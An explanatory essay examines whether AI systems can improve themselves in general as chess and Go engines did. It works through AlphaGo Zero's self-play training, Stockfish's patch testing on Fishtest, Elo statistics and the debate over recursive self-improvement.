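# Whether AI Can Improve Itself in General as Chess Engines Did

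## The argument from chess engines

A chess engine is a computer program that chooses chess moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match, and today no human player has a realistic chance against a good engine on an ordinary laptop. Programs took until 2016 to beat the best players at Go, an East Asian board game with far more possible positions than chess. That year AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. A year later DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without any human games, and became stronger than every earlier version of AlphaGo.

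Many people read these results as a preview. If a program can teach itself Go, they reason, another can teach itself to write software and do research, and it will leave programmers and researchers behind just as the game programs left the champions. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Chess and Go programs passed every human player.
2. They did so by learning from their own play.
3. People can set up the same mechanism for programming and other kinds of work.
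4. What a system learns there spreads to general ability.

The conclusion is that AI systems will pass people at intellectual work in general, and will need little human help to do it.

Nobody disputes that the engines surpassed humans, but only some did so by learning from their own play. AlphaGo Zero learned this way, as did AlphaZero, its successor for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi. Deep Blue relied on fast calculation and on chess knowledge that its makers largely wrote in by hand. Stockfish, the best-known engine today, falls in between, with volunteers proposing changes and automatic matches determining which ones are kept. Extending the argument to programming depends on finding a test of success that works as the rules of chess do, which determine the winner immediately and without error. The argument depends most on the claim that skill in one area spreads to others, because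 AlphaGo Zero, despite its strength, could only play Go.

### How a program learns from its own play

The part of a chess program that chooses the next move is its *policy*. When the program starts learning, its policy is close to random. After each game, the program receives a *reward*, a number that measures how well it did, such as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. *Reinforcement learning* is training that makes actions more likely when they led to a higher reward. In its simplest form, it makes the policy a little more likely to choose the program's moves from a won game, and a little less likely to choose those from a lost one. Nobody has to identify the good moves, because over millions of games they appear in wins more often than bad moves do, so the repeated adjustments make the policy favor them.

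*Search* means trying out many continuations before choosing a move, such as what could follow if White takes the pawn and Black checks. A program that searches plays better than its policy would alone. *Self-play* means training or testing a system on games against copies of itself, which solves the problem of finding a suitable opponent. A beginner learns little from a grandmaster who wins every game, but a copy is always about as strong as the program, improves along with it, and needs only computing time. The term also covers setups other than games, in which one copy of a model sets tasks and another attempts them.

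A *verifier* also has to judge the result. In chess, a short piece of code can apply the rules and recognise checkmate. Proof checkers do the same job for mathematical proofs written in a formal language. For a computer program, the verifier is usually a test suite, a set of small checks that run the program and compare its output with the correct output. For an essay, the verifier may have to be another AI model, whose judgement is subjective.

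A *language model* is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. Repeating the prediction produces sentences or code. ChatGPT and Claude run on models of this kind. In principle, the chess setup carries over to them. The model is the policy, each word is a move, and the finished piece of code is the finished game. Reinforcement learning can then train the model by running a test suite on the code and giving a reward of 1 if every test passes. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, credits this procedure with a number of recent gains, particularly in coding and mathematics. He also warns that these gains are on tasks with checkable answers and do not imply progress in the other abilities a self-improving system would need.

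Chess players measure strength with *Elo* ratings, which carry the name of the physicist Arpad Elo. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a lead of 200 points. 10^(−200/400) is about 0.316, and 1 / 1.316 is about 0.76, so the stronger player should collect about 76 points from 100 games. How many of those come from wins and how many from draws the formula leaves open. It also uses nothing except the difference between two ratings, so a rating has no meaning apart from the other players on the same scale.

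### Three meanings of self-improvement

After surveying 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* that researchers use "self-improvement" for everything from a chatbot revising its own draft to a system that carries out AI research. Three meanings matter for the argument from chess.

*Self-training* is any training of a model on outputs it produced itself. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned Go entirely from games it played against itself. Training improved its play but did not change the training procedure that DeepMind's engineers wrote. The strongest version of AlphaGo Zero is no more able to design a Go program than the weakest.

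Stockfish gets stronger year after year through automatic selection among changes proposed mostly by people. Versions of the engine play each other to decide which changes to keep, which is why it is natural to say that Stockfish improves itself. Without the people who propose changes, there would soon be few worth testing.

*Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which each improved AI system makes the next improvement easier or faster. The mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea in 1965, in a passage that Salvaggio quotes. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard professor of law and computer science, explains "recursive"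 with a family tree, in which one can ask who someone's parents are, then who their parents are, and so on. Similarly, one can ask an AI system to create a better system, then ask the new system to do the same. Zittrain asks how anyone would know what counts as "better". If each new system can also refine the definition, later systems may end up quite unlike earlier ones. He thinks the same problem shows how hard it is to start such a process.

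Recursive improvement therefore takes more than running a loop many times. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a second survey with the same main title, separates repeated optimisation from recursive improvement, in which gains in a system strengthen its capacity to produce further gains. Wen finds studies in which systems keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but nobody has yet established improvement that reliably accelerates. AlphaGo Zero is hard to classify by this standard, because each stronger version supplies better games for the next version to learn from, but the way of learning never changes. AI companies also disagree about the term. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some of them count any feedback from AI on model improvement, while others mean AI that works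 towards that goal fully autonomously.

People who make the argument from chess often shift between different meanings of "self-improvement." Someone might cite Stockfish's rating, explain it by AlphaZero's method and conclude with Good's intelligence explosion, as if all three were the same process. Stockfish's development relies on human ideas, so it is little evidence that a machine can supply them. AlphaZero did train itself to play Go, but this hardly shows that a program can redesign its own training.

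### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, debated in 2008 whether a single AI system could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They called such a jump "foom". When AlphaGo Zero appeared, Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, claimed it as evidence for his side.

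In Yudkowsky's telling, Hanson expected progress to come more from knowledge accumulated field by field and special-purpose components built by many companies than from the basic design, or "architecture", of any one system. AlphaGo Zero fits that picture badly. Players had spent centuries working out opening sequences and tactics. DeepMind discarded all of this knowledge, simplified the design, and had a superhuman player after three days of self-play. Yudkowsky put equal emphasis on the speed of progress. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never having come close to beating a professional to being so strong that their makers no longer bothered to play them against humans. Most of his original case for foom rested on recursive self-improvement, but this progress looked like foom without it.

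Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system and that AlphaGo is not a general intelligence, but he noted that people had also needed centuries to learn Go. He argued that a critic who appeals to the messiness of the real world must now assume that it holds very important facts which humans gathered slowly and which an AI could not absorb quickly, even if it got through centuries of human-style learning in three days. He wanted that assumption written down so that people could watch for evidence against it.

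Hanson replied that computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at particular tasks, such as sorting a list. Linear regression, the standard method of fitting a line to data, makes superhuman predictions in many fields. He considered AlphaGo Zero a new tool of this kind and thought its developers deserved praise for it. But most software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and the main difficulty is usually managing the complications. He therefore thought one more tool was weak evidence about the question he cared about, which was how fast a single system could grow relative to everybody else's across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. The complexity of existing broad and strong systems would be better evidence. The human brain is arguably one such system, and artificial ones would add to the evidence when they arrived. He agreed that neither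 view was easy to prove wrong.

Language models have since provided something closer to the evidence Hanson asked for, and Yudkowsky thinks it favours his side. In a later comment, Yudkowsky called it an unpleasant surprise how little architectural complexity systems need in order to generalise, and how fast they improve with more computing power. He also said, contrary to part of his earlier view, that scale alone might bring a system to human level or somewhat above without recursive self-improvement, and that progress might then stay at such a level for a while.

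### From games to programming and other work

Two people who helped create the method make the most direct case for using it outside games. David Silver led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that imitation has limits. A model that learns from human text can become competent at many things people do, but the text does not contain theorems nobody has proved, and developers have used up, or will soon use up, most of the data that could still improve a strong model. Artificial data from a fixed procedure does not help for long because the learner outgrows the procedure, so the data has to get better as the learner does. Self-play had that property in Go, and Silver and Sutton expect *experience*, meaning whatever an AI system encounters when it acts and observes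 the results, to have it in general.

Silver and Sutton's second argument is that when a human expert rates a model's answer before anyone has acted on it, the model cannot learn a strategy that the expert undervalues, however good the strategy is. They want "grounded" rewards instead, which come from the consequences of the model's actions. A language tutor could get its reward from the pupil's exam results, and a system looking for stronger materials could get its reward from measurements of tensile strength. Because a single number would be a poor guide to what people want, they propose a reward function that is itself a neural network. It would pick and combine signals according to the user's goal, and change as the user reports being satisfied or not. A small amount of human feedback could then steer a large amount of automatic learning.

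Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems trained by self-play equalled or beat people at backgammon, poker, StarCraft II and more, but "did not leap the gap" from closed problems with one exact reward to open-ended ones. Language models have the breadth that the game programs lacked, but not the programs' ability to discover things for themselves. Silver and Sutton expect the next systems to have both. Silver has since left DeepMind to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

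In January 2025, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that a version of the loop was already at work. OpenAI had recently built o1, a "reasoning" model that writes out its working at length before it answers, and had announced a successor, o3. In a comment that Willison (2025) quoted, gwern argued that much of the point of o1 was to generate training data for the next model. When o1 reaches the right answer after pages of false starts, its developers can cut the dead ends and train the successor on the clean version, so that the successor gets there more directly. As in Go, search and policy improve each other. More search raises a model's score at once, but the gains soon flatten, and past that point only a better policy helps. The results of the search are good material for training that policy. gwern cautioned that until such training produces skill on tasks far from the ones in the training,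 it may be a trick that raises benchmark scores only once.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, accepts that language models succeed at programming but denies that this success carries over to other fields. He told Annelies Gamble in *AI for the Real World* that they do well at code and mathematics because reasoning in those two fields consists more or less of manipulating symbols. Acting intelligently anywhere else requires predicting the consequences of one's actions, and he says language models are "completely incapable of doing this". In Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he argues that data from cameras and robots is messier and harder to predict than text. His new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" that learn from reality and predict what happens next. He expects code generation to become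 even more useful. In The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he says it has "a lot of applications" but is not a path to human-level intelligence.

If LeCun is right, the argument from chess would fail at its last step even if self-play on software worked perfectly. His view is closer to Silver and Sutton's than it looks, though, because they also suggest world models and think there is a limit to what AI can learn by imitating human text. They disagree about whether today's technology is a strong enough foundation. Silver and Sutton believe it is, given the right algorithms, while LeCun wants a new design.

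### Systems that build their successors

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, told the Los Angeles Times that AI research speeds up as AI does more of it, because AI works much faster than people do. Aguirre, whose non-profit is concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, thinks AI companies are now much closer to large leaps than they were, and he finds the prospect extremely frightening.

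Peter Bentley, professor of digital biology at University College London, called the idea that AI will start generating better and better AI by itself "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. The article had described an experiment in which a system called A-Evolve-Training tried out training techniques on a language model over four rounds, used the results to plan further experiments, and modestly raised the model's test scores. Bentley argues that programs have refined themselves from feedback for decades. Evolutionary computation, which breeds programs by variation and selection, works this way, as does reinforcement learning. A system that did the research for a more powerful successor without human expertise would be new, but it would have to improve its training and its hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world. Faster software does not make a chip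 factory or a clinical trial run equally fast. Silver and Sutton similarly concede that real drug trials cannot finish overnight, and suggest that this may naturally slow AI self-improvement.

John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that a kind of recursive self-improvement has already been going on for years. Developers use each generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next, he told the Los Angeles Times. Prominent researchers have also tried for years to get models to train and improve new ones, but by his account those efforts have brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

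## Stockfish: human ideas tested by automatic matches

Stockfish is a free chess engine that volunteers have developed in public since 2008. By 2024 it had won the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship nine times in a row, according to the Stockfish team. It only partly fits the popular story of a program that learns from its own play. People still come up with most of the changes, and how it evaluates positions now comes largely from another engine, Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing against itself.

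Besides its search, an engine like Stockfish needs an *evaluation*, which scores each position where the search stops. The search then works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side picks its best move. Most positions allow 20 to 40 moves, too many for the engine to follow them all very far. According to an estimate in Stockfish's FAQ, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per position on average when looking 50 half-moves ahead. Many small rules determine which moves the engine skips and which it examines more deeply, and a typical *patch*, or proposed change to the code, adjusts one of these rules.

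### From a patch to a new version

A volunteer with an idea edits a copy of the code and uploads it to GitHub, the website where the project keeps its code. Stockfish's rules for contributors, *CONTRIBUTING.md*, require a test on Fishtest for every change that affects how the engine plays. Fishtest, the project's testing system, distributes games between the new version and the current one to computers whose owners donate processing time. The Stockfish team reported that by 2023 Fishtest could run tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

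In the first games, each player has about ten seconds, plus a tenth of a second for each move. A patch that passes goes on to games about six times as long, because some changes help when the engine has little time and hurt when it has more. If the patch passes again, its author asks the maintainers to merge it into the official code. The next patch then has to beat the improved version.

One such patch, by Michael Chaly, entered the code on 1 January 2026. While it searches, Stockfish records which moves have worked well. Chaly's patch reduces each value in this record by a quarter whenever the engine starts on a new position, so that older results count for less. The patch passed after 115,520 short games and 63,672 long ones, according to *Dev Builds » 20260101-1453* (2026) in Next Chess Move's archive of Stockfish development versions.

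### Why a small gain takes so many games

Fishtest needs this many games because even good patches help very little. In the GitHub discussion *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, one user put the usual gain from a good patch at between half an Elo point and 2 points. By the Elo formula, a 2-point lead gives an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−2/400)) ≈ 0.5029

In 10,000 games, the better version should therefore score about 5,029 points, compared with 5,000 for an equal one. Chance alone can easily produce a difference that small.

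How many games it takes to tell the two apart depends on how much single results vary. Suppose that 48 percent of games end in draws and that wins and losses split the rest evenly, as they very nearly did in a large Fishtest run of April 2026. The standard deviation of one result, counted as 1, ½ or 0, is then about 0.36, and that of the average over n games is 0.36/√n. Suppose also that the test should pass a useless patch at most 5 percent of the time, and miss a 2-Elo patch at most 5 percent of the time. For this, the difference of 0.0029 has to be about 3.29 times the standard deviation of the average, which gives

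n ≈ (3.29 × 0.36 / 0.0029)² ≈ 170,000 games

Because of the square in this formula, detecting a gain of 1 Elo point takes about four times as many games as detecting a gain of 2.

Fishtest reduces the number of games it needs in two ways. The first is to play every opening twice, with the two versions swapping colours, and to count the pair as one result. If an opening favours White, White may well win both games, and the pair ends level. Counted separately, the two games would add a win and a loss, which is noise unrelated to the patch. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* reports a substantial saving from this method, which sorts pairs into five possible outcomes. In the April 2026 run, it lowers the effective standard deviation per game from 0.36 to about 0.26, which cuts the number of games needed from 170,000 to roughly 85,000.

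The second is to stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. A *sequential probability ratio test* compares two hypotheses, such as that the patch is worth nothing and that it is worth 2 Elo. As results come in, Fishtest calculates how much more probable they would be under the second hypothesis than under the first. The patch passes when this ratio reaches 19 to 1 and fails when it drops to 1 to 19. These limits come from the testers' chosen error rates of 5 percent, since 95 divided by 5 is 19. In the example, a patch worth exactly 0 or exactly 2 Elo would need about 42,000 games on average, half as many as with a fixed number of games. Patches with a value in between take longer.

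In practice the hypotheses depend on the kind of test. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists 0 and 2 points for Stockfish's short games, and 0.5 and 2.5 for the long ones. A patch that only simplifies the code gets an easier test, −1.75 and 0.25, since nobody expects it to make the engine stronger. The points are "normalised" Elo, which divides the gain by the spread of the results. Under the conditions of April 2026, 2 normalised points equal only about 1 ordinary Elo point, so Fishtest tests for even smaller gains than the example assumed.

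The patch in that April run changed how the engine decides to search less promising moves to a shallower depth. It needed 677,344 short games to pass, winning 175,301 and losing 174,041, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0515* (2026). That surplus of 1,260 wins is a gain of roughly two thirds of an Elo point.

### What the matches leave to people

People have to decide which test games to play and what to conclude from them, even though the rules of chess settle who won each game. In August 2026, a contributor submitted a neural network for evaluating positions, which he had trained with a new method. The method was about 5 percent faster and used less memory, so later experiments would need less computing. In short games, the new version lost slightly more often than it won, and it failed the test after 376,800 games. The network judged positions better but ran more slowly.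 The new version passed easily when Fishtest limited thinking by the number of positions searched instead of by the clock. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that it also passed by the clock in two series of much longer games and that the project adopted it, which a strict rule that every change must first pass in short games would have prevented.

People also have to make sure that the tests apply to the right code. In May 2026 Robert Nürnberg, a contributor, removed a change that the project had already merged, after noticing that its two test results came from different versions of the patch and that the version in the official code had failed in short games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260519-1641* (2026) includes his explanation. Fishtest itself checks statistically for donated computers whose results differ suspiciously from the rest.

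A machine does generate some of the changes. Stockfish's code contains many numbers that nobody knows how to set by reasoning, such as how much less deeply to search an unpromising move. Fishtest can tune them with a method called *simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation*. It shifts many numbers at once by small random amounts, plays the shifted version against one with the opposite shifts, and moves the numbers a little towards the winner's. Over thousands of games, this finds better settings. The method can only adjust numbers that a programmer has already put in the code. It cannot add a new rule.

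Language models could in principle also come up with new rules. In July 2025, the programmer Jost Triller wrote on the computer chess forum TalkChess that he had produced about 500 candidate patches with a language model. A few had passed the short test, but none had passed the long one. Two weeks later, he reported in *ChatGPT usage in computer chess?* that one had passed the long test, and linked to his request to merge it. According to posts that Matovic collected in *YATT*, scripts ran the first round of tests on a separate system, and Triller submitted the successful patches to Fishtest by hand.

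It is unclear whether the maintainers merged Triller's patch, and there is no public evidence that any other patch credited to a language model entered Stockfish in 2025 or 2026, though some contributors may well use AI assistants without mentioning it. One success among 500 candidates is weak evidence that the model produced a real improvement. If all 500 had been exactly neutral and had all gone through Fishtest, about 25 would have passed the short test by luck, and perhaps one would have passed the long test too. The real odds are hard to work out because Triller ran a first round of tests and many of the patches were probably harmful. Still, the more easily a machine can produce candidates, the more of the accepted ones will be lucky accidents, unless the tests become stricter.

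### A neural network with another engine as its teacher

Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with formulas that people wrote by hand, covering things like king safety and the arrangement of the pawns. Fishtest helped tune the numbers in these formulas. In August 2020 the project added a type of neural network called *NNUE*. The letters stand for "efficiently updatable neural network", in reverse order. A chess move changes only one or two pieces, so the engine can update a small part of the network's calculation instead of repeating all of it. This makes the network fast enough to run on an ordinary processor.

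The idea came from shogi programmers, and others adapted it for Stockfish. To train the first networks, Stockfish searched millions of positions to a moderate depth and recorded its evaluation of each. The network learned to predict these evaluations from the position of the pieces. A network that does this well provides, without a search, some of the information that the engine previously had to search for. When the engine then searches using the network's evaluations, it starts from better judgements.

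This was self-training, since the engine produced the examples itself. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports that the version with the network was about 93 Elo ahead of the version with the handwritten evaluation in a match of 60,000 short games. With more time and eight processor threads, the lead was 89 Elo over 40,000 games. The network gained this much even though it roughly halved the search speed, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. The project removed the handwritten evaluation in 2023.

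Shogi programmers and a few enthusiasts developed NNUE, one of the largest improvements in Stockfish's history, outside the official project and its cycle of small patches. That cycle keeps a change only if it helps almost at once, but a new kind of evaluation needs a lot of work before it can compete with one that people have tuned for years. Tests on Fishtest then confirmed the improvement.

The source of the training data soon changed. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that follows AlphaZero's method. For Stockfish 14, in 2021, Leela's developers provided billions of positions with Leela's evaluations. The Stockfish team combined them with billions of positions that Stockfish had evaluated, and said that using both sets was essential to its progress. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, drew on more than 100 billion positions of Leela data, according to the Stockfish team. For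 Stockfish 19, later in 2026, the team used hundreds of billions of positions and had a strong Leela network rescore all of them, so Stockfish's network learned to predict Leela's evaluation of every position.

Leela's network is large and needs a graphics processor to run well. Stockfish's network is tiny by comparison, and on the best hardware the engine can search more than 500 million positions per second. Stockfish therefore approximates Leela's evaluations with little computation and searches much faster than Leela does.

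Self-play has therefore shaped Stockfish, but mostly indirectly: Leela learns from its own games, and Stockfish's developers use the results. A better Stockfish does not in turn lead to a better Leela, so the two engines do not improve each other in a cycle. People also still design Stockfish's network and choose what information it receives. For Stockfish 18, volunteers added inputs that show which pieces are under threat. For Stockfish 19, they removed some of these as redundant and added others about pairs of pawns.

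### How fast Stockfish improves

Stockfish 14 was at least 400 Elo stronger than Stockfish 7, a leading engine of 2016. The team put the gain at about 80 Elo per year over five years. Later announcements give gains over the previous major version of up to 50 Elo for Stockfish 16, 46 for both Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18, and 44 for Stockfish 19.

Adding these figures up would be misleading for three reasons. First, the gains overlap. The Stockfish team also announced up to 20 Elo for version 17.1 over 17, and this gain is already part of Stockfish 18's 46. Second, each "up to" refers to the conditions with the largest gain. Third, a new version tends to do better against its close relative than against other engines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) found that Stockfish 13 was 631 Elo ahead of Stockfish 3 by the project's own tests, but only 379 ahead on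 a rating list that includes many different engines.

Computer Chess Index (2026) rates all versions on the same computer and with the same set of openings. Stockfish 14 was released about halfway between Stockfish 8 and Stockfish 18, which gives two periods of similar length to compare. The table shows the Elo gained in each period, for three lengths of game.

| Period | 8 seconds per player | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
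|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8 to 14 (November 2016 to July 2021) | 377 | 277 | 254 |
| Stockfish 14 to 18 (July 2021 to January 2026) | 144 | 71 | 102 |

The gains in the second period are less than half of those in the first, and well below the officially announced gains. From Stockfish 15 to 18, the official figures add up to 142 Elo, while the index shows gains of 92, 22 and 66 for the three lengths of game. These gains don't rise or fall steadily with game length, so the ratings are probably off by some tens of points.

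Draws explain part of the slowdown. Between top engines of similar strength, almost every game from a balanced opening now ends in a draw, particularly with more thinking time. Draws pull the average score towards one half, which shrinks the Elo lead. In an example from the Stockfish project, one engine wins 19 games, loses 2 and draws 79. It is clearly better than its opponent, but its score of 58.5 percent corresponds to a lead of only 60 Elo. If 98 of 100 games are draws and the better engine wins the other two, its lead is 7 Elo. The better engine can't increase that lead by improving unless the weaker one draws fewer games.

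Testers avoid this problem by starting from openings in which one side already has an advantage. The engine championship TCEC uses more lopsided openings in its higher leagues because too many games would otherwise be drawn. Stockfish's developers stopped measuring their progress from balanced openings in 2023 for the same reason. If the advantage is too large, the favoured side wins whichever version plays it, so the result is useless. *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* reports a test in which one copy of Stockfish searched twice as many positions per move as another. In about a quarter of the openings, the pair of games still ended in a tie.

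Elo gains are larger from lopsided openings than from balanced ones, so Stockfish 18's gain of 46 points is not on the same scale as the gains of 80 points per year before Stockfish 14. This makes it hard to tell how much of the slowdown comes from the engine and how much from the measurement. The two are related, because if perfect play leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an engine that rarely loses from the starting position has little left to gain there.

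### Better software or faster computers

Stockfish benefits from faster computers as well as from patches. To separate the two effects, Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, limited how many positions Stockfish 8, the 2016 version, could search, to imitate older machines. About 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older engines gave a rating for each speed. By this estimate, Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a 486, a home computer chip from 1994. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips to beat Kasparov in 1997. Hippke concluded that better software was worth about ten years of hardware progress, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in computing power. The experiment kept memory constant, which favours the modern program because a real 1994 computer had much less.

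Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, pointed out that such a comparison can mix up software improvements that would have helped at any time with those that only help on fast computers. The second kind exists because programmers design an engine for the machines they have. He offered a prize for experiments running new engines on old hardware and old engines on new hardware.

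Hippke then gave Stockfish 3, from 2013, a faster computer. A good processor of 2021 searched about eight times as many positions per second as one of 2013, and this speed closed 189 points of Stockfish 3's gap to Stockfish 13. That is 50 percent of the gap on the independent rating list and 30 percent in the project's own tests, so software would account for the other 50 to 70 percent of the progress in those eight years. Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing power to match Stockfish 13. Hippke tested only fast games, of 30 seconds or less.

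Software accounts for a larger share of the improvement over a longer period. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern computer, drawing 18 and winning none. This result puts its rating on the modern computer at about 2,690, compared with 2,415 on a 1994 Pentium. The gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish 13 on the modern computer is about 1,215 points, of which hardware explains 23 percent. Hardware's share falls because extra speed helps less and less. In the discussion of Christiano's question, Hippke estimated that doubling the speed of a very slow machine adds some 300 Elo, but that after about ten doublings the next one adds only 30.

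Not all of the remaining 77 percent should be credited to human ingenuity. Christiano warned that large computers produced some of the knowledge in modern engines, and that counting it as software could greatly overstate the returns to human research. For Stockfish, that knowledge includes settings tuned over many thousands of games on Fishtest and an evaluation that Leela learned through self-play on far more hardware than a home computer has.

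## AlphaZero: learning from its own games

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and its successor AlphaZero fit the argument from chess better than any other case. Stockfish depends on volunteers for its ideas and on Leela Chess Zero for its training data, but the DeepMind programs needed neither. Each started with random moves, played millions of games against itself, and became stronger than the best humans and the best earlier programs.

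The idea is much older than these programs. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro of IBM built TD-Gammon, a neural network that learned backgammon by playing against itself. After each move, training shifted the network's estimate of the winning chances slightly towards its estimate one move later, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. In *TD-Gammon, a Self-Teaching Backgammon Program, Achieves Master-Level Play*, Tesauro reported that the network reached a strong intermediate level with only the raw position as input. When he added hand-designed inputs of the kind experts use to judge a position, it played nearly as well as the world's best players.

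Self-play worked much less well in Go, where two programs that learned this way, NeuroGo and RLGO, remained weak amateurs. In chess, a 2015 program called Giraffe reached about the level of an international master, but it relied on hand-designed inputs and a conventional chess search. AlphaGo Zero differed from these programs mainly in using search to train its network, which was also much larger.

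### One training cycle

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network with two outputs. The *policy* gives a probability for each possible move in a position, and the *value* estimates who is winning, from −1 (a certain loss for the player to move) to +1 (a certain win).

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program improves this network. Before every move, the program searches ahead from the current position, guided by the network. The search usually finds better moves than the network would have chosen alone. The program plays one of these moves, then does the same for the other side, until the game ends and the rules determine the winner. Training then adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its values come closer to the results. The adjusted network guides the search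 in the next games, which makes the search stronger too, and the cycle repeats.

### How the search chooses moves

AlphaGo Zero uses *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds up a tree of possible continuations. Each step, or *simulation*, follows a line of moves from the current position until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree. The network evaluates this new position, and the search updates the average value of every move that led there. At each point along the way, the simulation follows the move with the highest

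Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

Here s is a position and a is a possible move in it. Q(s,a) is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move, from the point of view of the player making it. P(s,a) is the move's *prior*, the probability the network gave it beforehand. N(s,a) is the number of times simulations have tried the move, and N(s) is the total for all moves in the position. The constant c sets how strongly the search explores.

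The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with a high prior or few visits. The bonus shrinks each time a simulation tries the move, so a move with a high prior is tried often at first but less often later if its average value is poor.

Suppose c is 1 and the search has run 100 simulations. The network gave move A a prior of 50 percent, and A has had 70 visits with an average value of 0.10. Its bonus is 0.5 × 10/71, or about 0.07, for a total of 0.17. Move B had a prior of 10 percent and has had 5 visits with an average value of 0.30. Its bonus is 0.1 × 10/6, or about 0.17, for a total of 0.47. The next simulation therefore tries B.

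As the search examines B further, it finds better replies for the opponent, and B's average falls to 0.14. This is still above A's 0.10, so B continues to get most of the visits. After 1,600 simulations, the number AlphaGo Zero used for each move in training, B has 960 visits, or 60 percent. A has about 28 percent, and the other moves have the remaining 12 percent.

### What the network learns from a game

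The 60 percent becomes the network's new target for move B, to which it had given 10 percent. Training reduces a quantity called the *loss*, which measures how far the network's outputs are from their targets:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

In the first term, z is the result of the game for the player to move, +1 or −1, and v is the value the network gave the position. In the second, π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to move a, p(a) is the probability the network gave that move, and the sum runs over all moves. In the third, θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. The small constant k keeps the weights from growing too large, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

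If the player who chose B went on to win, and the network's value for the position was 0.2, the first term is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. With the network's original probabilities, and all the other moves grouped as one, the second term is about 1.69. It would fall to its minimum, 0.92, if the network gave 28, 60 and 12 percent. A single training step moves the network only a tiny part of the way, because the same weights have to work for millions of other positions.

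Move B's target would be 60 percent even if the player had lost the game. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, the result alone would determine whether B became more likely. AlphaGo Zero's search instead provides a separate target for each position, with a comparison of all the moves. The game's result trains only the value, though a more accurate value also improves the search.

At first, the network's values are meaningless, and searches are reliable only when they reach positions where the rules settle the result. The network therefore probably learns to judge late positions first, which then helps the search judge earlier ones. After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero greedily captured stones, as human beginners do. After 19 hours, its games showed the basics of controlling territory and keeping groups of stones alive. It learned about "ladders" only much later, although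 human beginners learn these long capturing sequences early.

A program that always played the move it rated highest would reach too few different positions. AlphaGo Zero therefore mixes random noise into the priors at the start of each search, and for the first 30 moves of a game it picks moves at random in proportion to their visits, instead of always playing the most visited one. In backgammon, the dice provide this variety.

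AlphaGo Zero also tested each new version of its network, much as Stockfish's developers look for statistical evidence that each patch helps. The new version played 400 games against the best version so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55 percent, equivalent to a lead of about 35 Elo. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used the latest network. It went through 700,000 training steps for each game it learned, without testing any step separately. If a step made the network worse, training on later games could still correct the mistake.

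### How strong the programs became

The first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million games. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after the full three days it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 in a match. It played on one machine with four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. It used nearly the same method as AlphaGo Zero, but started from human games and had some hand-designed inputs.

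To test what human games contribute, Silver and his colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict human players' moves. It predicted 54 percent of the moves in a set of professional games, compared with 49 percent for the self-taught network after three days of training. But the self-taught program was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training. For Go, this result supports Silver and Sutton's claim that imitating people limits how good a system can get.

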